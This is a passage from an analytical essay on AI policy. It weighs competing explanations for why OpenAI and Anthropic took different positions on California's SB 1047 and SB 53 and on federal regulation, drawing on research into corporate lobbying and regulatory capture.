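In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means an industry bends regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. Clark, by then at Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Gizmodo quoted his reply that working with start-ups had changed the company's views on regulation and on the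 need for a federal standard. Sacks was still making the accusation in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

The point about start-ups is weak because SB 53 exempts them from most of its requirements. Amodei told KQED that he did not want Anthropic "even just [to] be accused of stifling competition".

The argument that Anthropic gains against its large rivals is stronger. Its endorsement said that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did, and that without the law laboratories might cut back on safety to compete. The law therefore required little change from Anthropic and stopped others from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety. In December 2025 Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). But a rule that benefits a company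 can also protect the public. OpenAI already had most of the same practices, so the law would have required little change from it too, which makes its failure to endorse SB 53 harder to explain.

Some people worried about AI safety criticised Anthropic for the opposite reason. A commenter in the forum thread *What's the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?* found Anthropic's preference for punishing actual catastrophes over requiring preventive measures "particularly concerning". This objection is stronger than Sacks's because a disaster could easily cost more than the company responsible is worth, and the threat of damages beyond that amount has no further deterrent effect.

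### Research on how companies influence AI policy

Most of the 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) thought companies gained influence before a bill came to a vote. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss. Thirteen named direct advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the management of information. The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none, whereas Sacks feared rules that favoured a large company. Because the study relies on expert opinion, it can't measure how much any company changed a law.

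OpenAI has clearly tried to set the policy agenda. Lehane gave states three elements for their safety laws and possible presidential candidates five questions about AI. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the Financial Times that the industry was lobbying as much to deter regulation as to win government support.

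Companies also have information that officials lack. The law article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast innovation, this gap in knowledge and concentrated resources make AI regulation especially easy to capture, because lawmakers turn to the companies they regulate for expertise. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls the companies' control of narrative and regulation a significant threat to the rule of law.

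The newest data only partly support the worry about information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal requests and proposals about AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites. A group of 38 organisations, only ten of them businesses, made 55% of all self-citations.

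So businesses did not overwhelm officials with evidence in these comments. Kwon's letter on SB 1047 likewise relies on assertion. But a company that described its own unpublished tests would score low on a count of citations, even if its comment was useful. Tran and colleagues could not tell whether the citations affected any official decision. They note that industry has much more influence through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

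### A preference for federal rules

If OpenAI simply believed that the federal government should regulate frontier safety, it would oppose state laws on the subject regardless of their content and support strong federal bills when it could. Its letter on SB 1047 and its later requests for preemption are consistent with that belief.

OpenAI's stated preference for federal rules does not fit with its support for SB 3444 in Illinois, a state bill on the same subject. OpenAI also has not endorsed all of the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic, too, preferred federal rules, but it backed SB 53 while it waited for them. OpenAI may sincerely prefer federal rules, but it could have done the same.

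### Learning from new evidence

A company learning from evidence would ask for stronger rules as its models became more capable, and those rules would address what had gone wrong. OpenAI's August 2026 request for monitoring during training fits this pattern well, because it followed the attack on Hugging Face.

Altman asked for a licensing agency when GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model. By March 2025, the company had much stronger models but wanted only a voluntary scheme.

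The idea of compulsory outside oversight was also familiar to OpenAI. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), published while Clark still worked there, proposed that governments license private regulators and make AI companies buy oversight from them. It argued that public regulation moved much more slowly than AI and that safety still depended heavily on voluntary efforts. Six years later OpenAI endorsed SB 813, California's bill on independent assessors. New evidence probably explains the timing and content of some requests in the summer of 2026, but not the weaker requests before them.

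### Researchers and the policy team

OpenAI's researchers may also want to cooperate while its government affairs staff do not. If so, researchers would publicly disagree with the company's lobbying, and technical work with governments would go better than political work. Both have happened. OpenAI gave British testers unusually deep access in the same summer that its lawyers subpoenaed Encode, and Achiam criticised the subpoenas. In 2024, employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta signed a letter supporting SB 1047, according to Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter in Support*.

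Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit as a governance researcher at OpenAI that year, also backed SB 1047. He told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft had given an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. He believed the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. "I don't think the company should be trusted to follow their own procedures appropriately," he said. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to raise issues, including with government agencies.

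However, senior executives made many of the decisions that critics object to. Altman threatened to leave Europe, Kwon signed the letter against SB 1047, and Brockman funded Leading the Future. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote with Altman in June 2026 about slowing development when needed, so researchers and leadership did not always disagree. Staff at Google and Meta also disagreed with their employers, so internal dissent is not unique to OpenAI.

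Departures may do more than disagreements to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic diverged, if people who wanted binding rules tended to leave OpenAI. Clark remained interested in private regulators after moving to Anthropic, and in 2024 Amodei suggested such a system to Newsom as one way to make safety plans effective. But Clark and Kokotajlo are only two cases, and Kokotajlo did not leave over a bill.

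### Commercial interest

Commercial interest fits more of OpenAI's record than any other explanation. A company following that interest would support rules that burden it little or fall mainly on others, resist rules that expose it to lawsuits or let officials stop a release, and start negotiating once a law looked likely. OpenAI fought the high-risk label in Brussels, proposed that agreements it had already signed count as compliance with California law, and supported a liability shield in Illinois. It asked Congress for binding rules after two states had passed their own. Three of the four bills it endorsed in September 2026 put their main duties on others.

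Some episodes don't fit this pattern well. OpenAI signed the whole EU Code when some rivals would not. It also supported SB 1119, which lets people sue the company over harm to children, though by then the legislature had passed the bill and a stricter ballot measure was a possible alternative.

Anthropic is harder to fit into this explanation. In August 2024 it was, like OpenAI, a San Francisco company selling frontier models, and it faced the same duties under SB 1047. Anthropic may profit from a reputation for safety, but if commercial interest can explain both supporting and opposing the same bill, it doesn't predict which a company will do. OpenAI's leaders had a choice that summer, and Anthropic's letter shows that the other option was commercially workable for a competitor.

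The explanation better accounts for when OpenAI changes its position, which has mostly been when binding rules became likely. If that is right, OpenAI's support for regulation should weaken if Congress or the courts strike down the state laws without replacing them, which neither has done.
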